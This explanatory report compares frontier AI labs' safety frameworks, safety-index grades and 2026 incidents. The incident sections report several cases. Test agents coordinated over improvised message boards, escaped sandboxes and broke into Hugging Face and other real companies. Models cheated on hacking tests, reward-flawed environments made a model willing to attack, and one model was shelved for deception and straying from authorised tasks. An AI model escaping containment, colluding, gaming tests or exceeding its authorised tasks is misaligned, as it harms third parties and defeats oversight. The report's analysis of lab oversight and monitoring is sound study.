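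The quiz came straight after the task, so it doesn't show whether the difference lasts. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a later experiment with logic puzzles that also tested people after taking the AI away. It reports that people used AI more when it cost them less to ask, and that those who asked for help did worse once they no longer had it. Asking for help was again a choice, so weaker learners may have asked more often.

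If junior staff gain the most speed from AI but also learn less from their work, their output could move closer to that of senior staff while the supply of good reviewers shrinks. A lab might not notice, because the systems that track AI use at work record how people apply existing skills much better than whether they acquire new ones, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. The loss would matter less to labs if AI reviewers improved faster than human reviewers declined.

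### The trial that would answer the question

No published trial of coding tools appears to have randomised whole organisations or measured how many defects their reviewers catch. Cui and colleagues came closest on both counts, because two of the companies they studied assigned some or all developers by team, and Microsoft recorded what reviewers did. Assigning by team reduces a bias in trials that randomise individuals. If developers with AI give their colleagues too many changes to review, the whole team slows down, including people without AI, so a comparison between teammates would overstate what the organisation gains.

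To test whether AI widens the gap, researchers would first measure how thoroughly a large number of organisations check their work. They would then randomly choose half of the careful organisations and half of the careless ones to get new AI agents several months early, and count escaped defects at all of them. The result of interest is:

widening = (rise in defects due to AI at careless organisations) − (rise in defects due to AI at careful organisations)

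At the earlier pair of labs whose review kept pace with output, weekly defects rose by 80 at one and 20 at the other, so the gap widened by 60. Researchers would need to measure output in the same way to find out whether the careless organisations also sped up more.

Such a trial would have to be very large. Comparing AI's effect between two equal halves of a sample roughly doubles the standard error. With as much data as Cui and colleagues had, it would be about 21 percentage points, so a difference in AI's effect on output of less than about 40 points wouldn't be statistically significant. Assigning whole organisations would make the estimate even less precise, because people who work together tend to have similar results.

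It would also face METR's problem, because few organisations would now agree to wait for better AI. An easier trial would let everyone use AI and randomise the checking. For example, half the organisations could add a second review of AI-written changes while the others carried on as before. This would show how much the extra review slows people down and how many defects it stops, but not how AI itself affects the gap.

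There are too few frontier labs to randomise, but a single lab could run this second kind of trial by randomising its own teams or code changes. To measure the catch rate, it could plant known flaws in copies of real changes, then remove any that reviewers missed before running the code. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted flaws under one review method and 40 of 100 under the other, the lab could estimate the 20-point difference to within about 14 points. If a second lab used the same flaws, outsiders could compare the two labs' catch rates directly.

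## How far apart are the labs in what they publish about safety?

No lab has published catch rates from a test like that, so outsiders have to judge the practice gap mostly from documents. The main ones are safety frameworks, policies that state which AI capabilities would lead a developer to run more tests or add safeguards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers nine companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Five of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have published a framework, while DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have not.

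### Thresholds for AI that automates AI research

The table compares the frameworks. The entries for Meta and xAI are based on the institute's assessment, as are those on who can stop a release at Google DeepMind.

| Developer | Threshold for automated AI research | What crossing it leads to | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its researchers, or AI doubles the pace of progress | More logging, security and alignment checks; outside review of heavily redacted risk reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
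| OpenAI (April 2025 version) | Two levels, High and Critical | High: tighter security. Critical: safeguards during development | Company leadership, with advice from a safety group |
| Google DeepMind | AI greatly speeds up progress, or could replace a research team | Tighter security and a safety review | No clear authority |
| Meta | Thresholds undisclosed | Unclear without the thresholds | Management; the board has no power over deployment |
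| xAI | No test results on AI research | No procedure links thresholds to release decisions | No defined authority |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | No published framework | | |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its threshold for automated AI research is met if Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

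In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, computing power normally grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Progress doubles if two years' gain, which is 81-fold, comes in one year. If computing power still grew only threefold in that year, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, as much as in three normal years. Automation might therefore have to triple the pace of work on algorithms to double overall progress.

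OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets its levels differently. A model reaches High in "AI self-improvement" when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, measured against how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research agent, or if, for several months, it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. A lab that had doubled its rate of progress could be at Anthropic's threshold but far from OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. OpenAI's High level looks much easier to reach than either of those. If one company declared a threshold met and the other didn't, that wouldn't show which had automated more.

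OpenAI tightens security when a model reaches High capability in self-improvement. At Critical capability, it requires safeguards while the model is still in development, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, points out that OpenAI had not specified what those safeguards would be.

For this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, such as training data that conflicts with the published principles for its models. It also plans alignment assessments and ambitious security research. Its recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding. For instance, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious insider, up to the chief executive, couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

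#### Has any lab declared the threshold met?

In August 2026, Anthropic said its models did not meet its threshold, but it was less confident than before. Its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, so better models no longer scored noticeably higher, according to a Benzinga article on Webull. In September, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low for its Mythos 5.1 model, which it judged well below its human researchers.

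METR's October estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled is uncertain, and Anthropic must also judge whether the trend will lead to further acceleration.

Anthropic had also revised the definition in July. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, and AI keeps it at the old rate, then AI has doubled the pace, but Anthropic wouldn't consider the threshold met because progress overall isn't accelerating. The company says it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". The revision may be reasonable, but it makes the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic made it when it was getting close to the threshold.

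OpenAI's clearest declaration came in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cyber capabilities.

### Rules for models that stay inside the company

A rule that applies only before a model's release may never cover some of the models that matter most for automation. Anthropic uses an unreleased model called Model 2 heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

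The public knows about Model 2 because Anthropic described it in a risk report. Anthropic's policy requires these reports every three to six months. They must cover any internal model that poses significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports, including any model that does large-scale research with full autonomy. If Anthropic concludes between reports that it has such a model, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of reaching that conclusion. A company that was slow to assess its own model could therefore use it for months before publishing the analysis.

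OpenAI told the institute that external testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before that use begins. But OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external tests relate to internal use, so the others may do no better.

Google DeepMind has added internal deployment to its framework, and California now requires large developers' frameworks to address it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, January 2026) explains why such rules may still miss a lot. It can be unclear whether a law covers a system that the company never releases. Assessments can soon be out of date because companies keep changing the systems they use internally. Regulators also know much less about those systems than the companies do.

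### Who has the final decision

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the risk report only if the decision depends heavily on the argument that other developers already pose similar risks.

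At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, but its leadership makes the final decision. The institute's reviewers want OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override that group. They also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the agreement of senior executives.

The five published frameworks differ less on who can block a release than their grades suggest. None appears to give anyone outside senior management a general power to block one. Anthropic describes its procedure in much more detail than xAI does, which makes it easier to check whether the company followed it. But at both companies, a chief executive who wanted to release a model could probably do so.

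### Weaker promises to pause, more reporting

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company now promises to delay development in more limited circumstances.

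- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This applies only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay as needed until it matches them.

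Anthropic says it may also pause in other circumstances but doesn't promise to. The conditions leave out what may be the most likely situation, where several labs are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone in that case, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

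Other labs have made similar changes. According to the institute's report, OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind and Meta have also retreated from commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) calls this a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

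Labs have tightened other commitments over the same period. The dated changes below show how often the one company with a detailed public log has loosened and tightened its commitments.

| Date | Tightened at Anthropic | Loosened at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI research | Full assessments every six months instead of three |
| March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold into two levels | Dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
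| February 2026 | Required regular risk reports and public safety goals | Dropped the unconditional commitment to pause |
| April 2026 | Let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | |
| July 2026 | Required public notice of redactions | Made the AI research threshold harder to meet; limited unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

Some of the loosening had a safety reason. For example, Anthropic found that testing every three months made teams repeat assessments instead of improving them. Overall, though, Anthropic now promises to tell people more about its risks but promises less about what it will do if they are high.

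The other labs' changes are harder to date, but several also added content. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation and misalignment, and Meta's gives more detail about the threats it covers. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened controls on its research systems and began preparing a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

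Safety promises that depend on what competitors do could narrow the gap in practice, either by raising weaker standards or by lowering stronger ones. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's much better safeguard if it costs about the same to adopt, which would help weaker practice catch up. But a promise that lapses when competitors are careless lets a careful lab lower its standards towards theirs.

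### How the institute grades companies

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its index since November 2024. For the latest, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, safety benchmarks and news reports, and sent each company a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing.

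Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in each domain they knew about, and could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the experts' grades for each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

Anthropic's grades in the six domains were C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+, which convert to an average of 2.55. Its published score is 2.66, presumably because the institute averaged the domain scores before rounding them to letters. Small differences in score can therefore change a letter grade. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the report's text. A C+ starts at 2.3, so the C appears to be correct, and OpenAI's drop from a C+ in the previous edition might reflect only a tiny change in score.

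The best labs may be far ahead of the others and still do too little to check that their models are safe. The index measures companies against absolute standards, so all of them could in principle get an A, but none scored above C+ overall. Even Anthropic and OpenAI got only a D+ for existential safety, which covers their plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers found that no company had run trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests.

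### Has the spread between the labs grown?

The table shows the overall grades in all four editions. The 2024 grades come from an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, and the July 2025 grades come from Stocktwits. The later report repeats the December 2025 grades, which Fortune (2025) also describes.

| Company | November 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
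|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D+ or lower | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | | | D- | D- |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | | F | D | F |
| Mistral | | | | F |

The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring companies grew between the last two editions of the index. In December 2025, it was at most 2 points, because Anthropic's C+ meant a score between 2.3 and 2.7 and Alibaba's D- meant one between 0.7 and 1.0. By July 2026, Anthropic was 2.19 points ahead of DeepSeek, which had become the lowest-scoring of the same eight companies. Including Mistral makes the gap 2.33 points, but that further increase comes from adding a company to the index.

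The new criteria didn't cause all of this change. The institute kept 35 indicators from December and added two to the current harms domain, on major incidents and military use. The indicators in the other five domains stayed the same. Across four of those domains (safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing), the average grade for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind has risen from about 2.1 to 2.2 since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The average for the other five companies has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6. The gap grew from 1.3 to 1.6 points, mostly because the lower group's average fell.

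Over a full year, though, there is no clear trend. Of the seven companies in the July 2025 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek had kept their grades by July 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai had risen, and xAI had fallen. The low grades mostly improved in December 2025 and then dropped again, so a comparison starting that month would show a widening gap, while one starting in July 2025 might not.

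New reviewers can also change the grades. Robert Trager, a governance expert, joined the panel for the latest edition. If five people graded a domain and a new member graded a company one letter lower than the person they replaced, the domain score would fall by 0.2 and the overall score by about 0.03. One reviewer therefore couldn't explain the whole change, but several people becoming stricter could. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check how much the reviewers disagreed.

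### How disclosure affects the grades

Reviewers can't give a company much credit if it publishes little. The institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Companies rarely disclose how much they spend on protecting their models from theft, so the institute can't assess that spending. It also warns that its method may undervalue safety culture.

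Some indicators reward disclosure directly. Information sharing makes up a sixth of the overall score, and one of its ten indicators is whether the company answered the institute's survey. xAI did not return the survey, for the first time since the first edition, and its grade for information sharing fell from C to D. A one-point fall in one domain lowers the overall score by about 0.17, and xAI's overall score fell by at least 0.35, so information sharing could account for a substantial part of the fall. But xAI's grades for safety frameworks and governance also fell, and reviewers criticised it for serious harms, including the reported use of its Grok model to make sexual images of minors.

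The problem is worse for companies that publish almost nothing. On governance, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies received an F in that domain, which may mean only that reviewers had no evidence of good practice, rather than that they had evidence of bad practice.

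To correct for some national differences, the institute gave reviewers a guide to Chinese law and technical standards. A Chinese company may follow government rules without publishing its own policy. The guide should help reviewers avoid treating every missing document as carelessness, but it doesn't show what happens inside the company.

The grades still have some value, because publishing tests is itself a useful safety practice that lets outsiders find errors in them. But if two labs check their work equally well and only one publishes the results, the index will give that lab a higher grade.

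### Other ways to grade a lab

Another nonprofit, SaferAI, analyses and ranks companies' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's panel uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence when it grades frameworks, so the two assessments aren't fully independent. A lab with a good framework document but poor practice could score well in both assessments.

METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, including passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, to check whether the evidence supported the company's conclusion about the risk from automated research. It found that the section did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic then shared more information, including an internal review and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster research. METR reached the same finding about the section in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

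Anthropic had the best grade in the index but still published a weak argument on the subject that matters most here, although that doesn't mean its conclusion was wrong or the risk was high. METR could find the weakness because Anthropic had set out its argument and let outsiders see the evidence. There is no comparable review of DeepSeek or xAI, so METR's method can't yet be used to rank the labs.

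In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency alone can't show whether a developer's safety claims are true, because much of the relevant detail is legitimately confidential and takes expertise to understand. They want independent auditors to have secure access to this information, and propose four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit of limited duration to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. If two labs then published the same safety claim, readers would know how thoroughly auditors had checked it at each lab.

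Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when its models have crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusion. The trust can request a review at other times, but according to Mowshowitz, it had not requested one for the August report. Anthropic has also allowed outside reviews voluntarily, as it did for METR's October assessment, but it could stop doing so.

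### Promises and practice

The main objection to using frameworks as evidence is that they are promises, which staff can ignore and managers can rewrite. They may also cover rare catastrophes but leave out the everyday checks that determine a lab's catch rate. Anthropic's policy recommends code review as one defence against sabotage by AI, but sets no target for how much AI-written code people should review or how many defects they should catch. A lab could therefore comply with the whole policy while its code review got worse.

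A lab's practice can differ from its published safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had turned off its bioweapon filters for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Its policy describes such filters as part of the protection it will maintain or improve. The policy also allows exemptions for trusted users, so turning the filters off may not have broken the letter of every promise. Still, someone reading only the policy would have thought Anthropic had more protection than it did.

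Outsiders can check a published promise and complain when a company breaks it, which they can't do with a lab that has promised nothing. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* compares Anthropic's actions with its policy after the company gave selected users access to its Mythos model. It concludes that Anthropic missed a requirement to publish an analysis, although the policy was ambiguous in places. It argues that the lapse mattered little for catastrophic risk but was a sign that the company had trouble following a checklist.

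A framework can also make a company check itself. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It says these lapses posed minimal risk. The contractor exchanges became public in the kind of report that Anthropic's policy now requires, which must describe important departures from earlier safeguards.

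OpenAI's response to its new model's hacking abilities is better evidence that a framework can affect what a lab does. The company had defined a Critical level before it had a model that might reach it. When it couldn't rule that level out, it moved work to more secure environments and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. However, the eWeek report also links these measures to a model that had already accessed external systems during a test, so OpenAI might have acted without the framework.

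Legal duties make some promises more enforceable. GovAI says that the companies' voluntary frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, explaining how its practices fit emerging legal requirements. Anthropic also keeps a separate framework for compliance. A company can still weaken its voluntary policy as long as it meets the law. Chan and colleagues point out that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover internal AI research or don't specify which measurements companies must report. The law may therefore require a lab to publish a policy but not to show how well it checks AI-written research.

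### The size and trend of the practice gap

Labs differ widely in what they publish about safety. Anthropic publishes thresholds, regular risk reports and a log of changes, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud publish no safety framework. Some of this gap probably reflects a difference in practice, because detailed risk reports require tests, logs and staff to write them, and a lab that had all of these would have some reason to show it. But the documents aren't enough to measure the difference in practice. They also provide little evidence about differences among the three leading labs, whose frameworks use different thresholds and leave the final decision to management.

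The trend is even less certain. Grades moved apart in the first half of 2026, when labs were rapidly handing more research to AI, but other factors could explain the change. xAI's grade fell for reasons that include an unanswered survey and harm from its products, and Meta's rose somewhat with a fuller framework. None of the 37 indicators measures how much of a lab's research AI does or whether review has kept up with it, so a lab's catch rate could have halved between two editions without changing its grade.

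## Do the incidents of 2026 show careful labs doing better?

Accidents are more direct evidence of how well a lab checks its work than policies or grades. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. These are four of the five companies in the Future of Life Institute's index that publish a safety framework, so a framework isn't enough to prevent such accidents. It is much harder to tell whether careful labs have fewer accidents, because a lab that checks more thoroughly finds more of them, but the labs' responses are easier to compare.

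### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tests its models' hacking skills by giving agents difficult exercises in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. Chan and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated over an improvised message board. The agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to their exercises. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

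Hugging Face detected the attack first and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. It connected the two events the next day and made a public announcement on 21 July.

That was a quick disclosure, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes much earlier signs that the company had missed. Agents first used a message board on 12 May, during a training run. In late May, a team at the company noticed agents posting messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the shared software that hosted the board. The leaders handling that failure didn't know about the board or understand what it meant. Staff rebuilt the software, which happened to erase the messages. They then restarted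 the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

OpenAI also had tools that might have stopped the attack. It was already using AI to monitor the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not the agents in these tests. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The version it had in July might have done worse, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors with hindsight. Even so, OpenAI seems to have had the capacity to oversee these agents without using it.

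Outsiders later found more cases, which Willison (2026) logs in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*. In September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI agents had exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis, and later that agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of code, in May. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation searched its sites, which include Wikipedia, and found activity by OpenAI agents there too. OpenAI's quick announcement in July therefore covered only part of what its agents had done, and it isn't clear how much of the rest the company knew about.

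### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It checked 141,006 test runs, found three break-ins by the next day and published them six days later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An outside testing company, Irregular, had built the exercises. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

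In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from a real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. In October, it described further activity by its agents on websites it didn't name. Willison quotes a New York Times report that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

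Anthropic also changed its explanation of the break-ins. In July it blamed the test setup more than the models, because Claude had treated the real targets as simulated in its written reasoning. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that its models had coordinated, concealed what they did or pursued goals beyond the exercise.

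The second explanation makes Anthropic's models look worse than the first did, so publishing it is some evidence of care. But the company's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and the problem persists in newer models. In a simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30%.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) bears most directly on whether labs automate work faster than they can check it. During reinforcement learning, models practise on tasks called environments, and some flawed environments reward cheating. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about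 a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

So Anthropic, the lab with the best grade in the index, produced work faster than it could review it, then stopped to let review catch up. Anthropic suspects that the flaws it failed to remove contributed to the break-ins. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating, and the model became willing to attack outside systems in simulations. The result supports the suspicion, but Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's behavior.

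### One contractor's mistake at four labs

Irregular also tested models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular considers the cases at all four labs a single issue and told the labs about it in late July, though Anthropic says it found its own cases and notified Irregular. These cases allow a fairer comparison than most because the labs faced a similar problem and learned of it at about the same time.

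| Lab | What its models did | When the public learned | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broke into real systems in four separate exercises | 30 July, and September for the fourth | Detailed reports by the company |
| OpenAI | Attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target | By 5 August | A post by the company |
| Meta | Exploited a security flaw at another company | 5 August | A short statement confirming a press report |
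| Google | Got into three companies' systems | 18 September | Confirmation after the Wall Street Journal asked |

None of the four labs prevented the problem. Anthropic's first case dated from January and Google's from May, but nobody seems to have noticed any of them until late July. Anthropic admits it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the test environment itself. Experts told Axios that such weaknesses were preventable (*Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, 2026).

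The labs did differ in what they disclosed. Google had decided its cases didn't require a public announcement, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, gave the reason that "the model acted appropriately", as quoted in Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026). In all three cases, the model took no information and stopped once it had worked out it was in the wrong systems. Google says it informed the three companies and revised its testing, according to Free Press Journal's *Gemini Autonomously Hacked Three Real Companies During Google's Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

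Anthropic's research model had also stopped when it identified its target as real, and Anthropic published that case within a week, so it seems to have a lower threshold for disclosure. That gives other labs more chance to learn from Anthropic's mistakes, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's tests were safer than Google's.

Meta published the least. In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026), an NPR reporter called the company's statement "very brief and vague". Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would issue "a full retrospective".

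These differences may partly reflect decisions that staff made under pressure, without a rule to follow. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios (*Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*) that OpenAI had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents and that other labs were in the same position.

### Why counting incidents can mislead

Suppose a careful lab has 10 incidents in a year and detects 80% of them, while a careless lab has 40 and detects 10%. If both publish everything they find, the careful lab reports 8 incidents and the careless lab reports 4, so the careful lab looks twice as dangerous despite having a quarter as many incidents. If the careless lab then improved its monitoring enough to detect half of its incidents, it would report 20 and seem five times as dangerous as before.

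Anthropic knew of none of its break-ins until late July, and its count rose from zero to three to four only because it kept searching. The two victims it managed to reach before its first announcement hadn't noticed anything either. If Anthropic hadn't looked, the public might never have heard about these cases.

The count also depends on how many risky tests a lab runs. A lab that never tests its models' hacking skills can't have an accident during such a test, but it might release a dangerous model without knowing it. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. To compare that rate with another lab's, outsiders would need to know how many similar runs the other lab made and how thoroughly it searched them.

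An outside tester can avoid some of these problems by giving different labs' models the same tests. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that every model it tested tried at least sometimes to cheat on its hacking tests by doing something prohibited or outside the task. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

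This comparison favours Anthropic, but it covers one model from each lab, and newer models can behave differently. Later in July, the institute deliberately gave agents internet access in a set of tests. In 19 of 122 attempts, agents took unsanctioned actions online, some of them aimed at real people. Willison notes that most of the reported cases involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and a few GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts could also mislead if the institute ran more attempts with one model than with the other.

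### Outside investigators and new rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both invited METR to investigate, and OpenAI got results sooner. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis the same day. But OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period excludes the warning signs in May and the last six days of the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems.

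Anthropic signed its agreement later but gave METR broader access. METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides can extend it. A separate METR review, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), identified gaps in how OpenAI watched its internal agents, and OpenAI extended its monitoring.

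Both labs also changed how they test and train models. OpenAI now requires models' reasoning to be monitored whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. When an alert of the highest severity goes off, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and approve restarting it. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

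Anthropic paused its hacking tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. If a model tries to leave a test environment, software now blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers to verify that their environments are sealed, tell models what is off limits and confirm that each exercise has a solution. OpenAI's experience supports checking for solutions. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises in the test behind the Hugging Face attack, and 93% of the exercises agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

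Both labs made most of these changes after an accident, though not always one of their own. One lab's disclosure can improve checking at another. Anthropic might not have found its own cases in July if OpenAI hadn't published first.

### The shelved model and the dismissed researchers

OpenAI's decision in September to shelve a model is better evidence that it will act on a warning sign without waiting for an accident. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

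Shelving the model probably cost OpenAI some revenue, but the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A lab with no replacement nearly ready would face a harder choice. Cancelling a release doesn't necessarily stop staff from using the model internally. Other labs may have shelved models without telling anyone, so this case can't show that OpenAI is more willing than they are to shelve one.

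In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

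Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the evidence from the investigation. A careful lab needs to protect sensitive information, such as details of unfixed security flaws. But outside reviewers depend on staff who feel free to talk to them. If the dismissals made OpenAI's staff more guarded, reviewers would find fewer problems there and the company would look safer than it was. Written permission for staff to share confidential information, as in Anthropic's agreement with METR, should make such disputes less likely.

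### Silence from xAI and the Chinese developers

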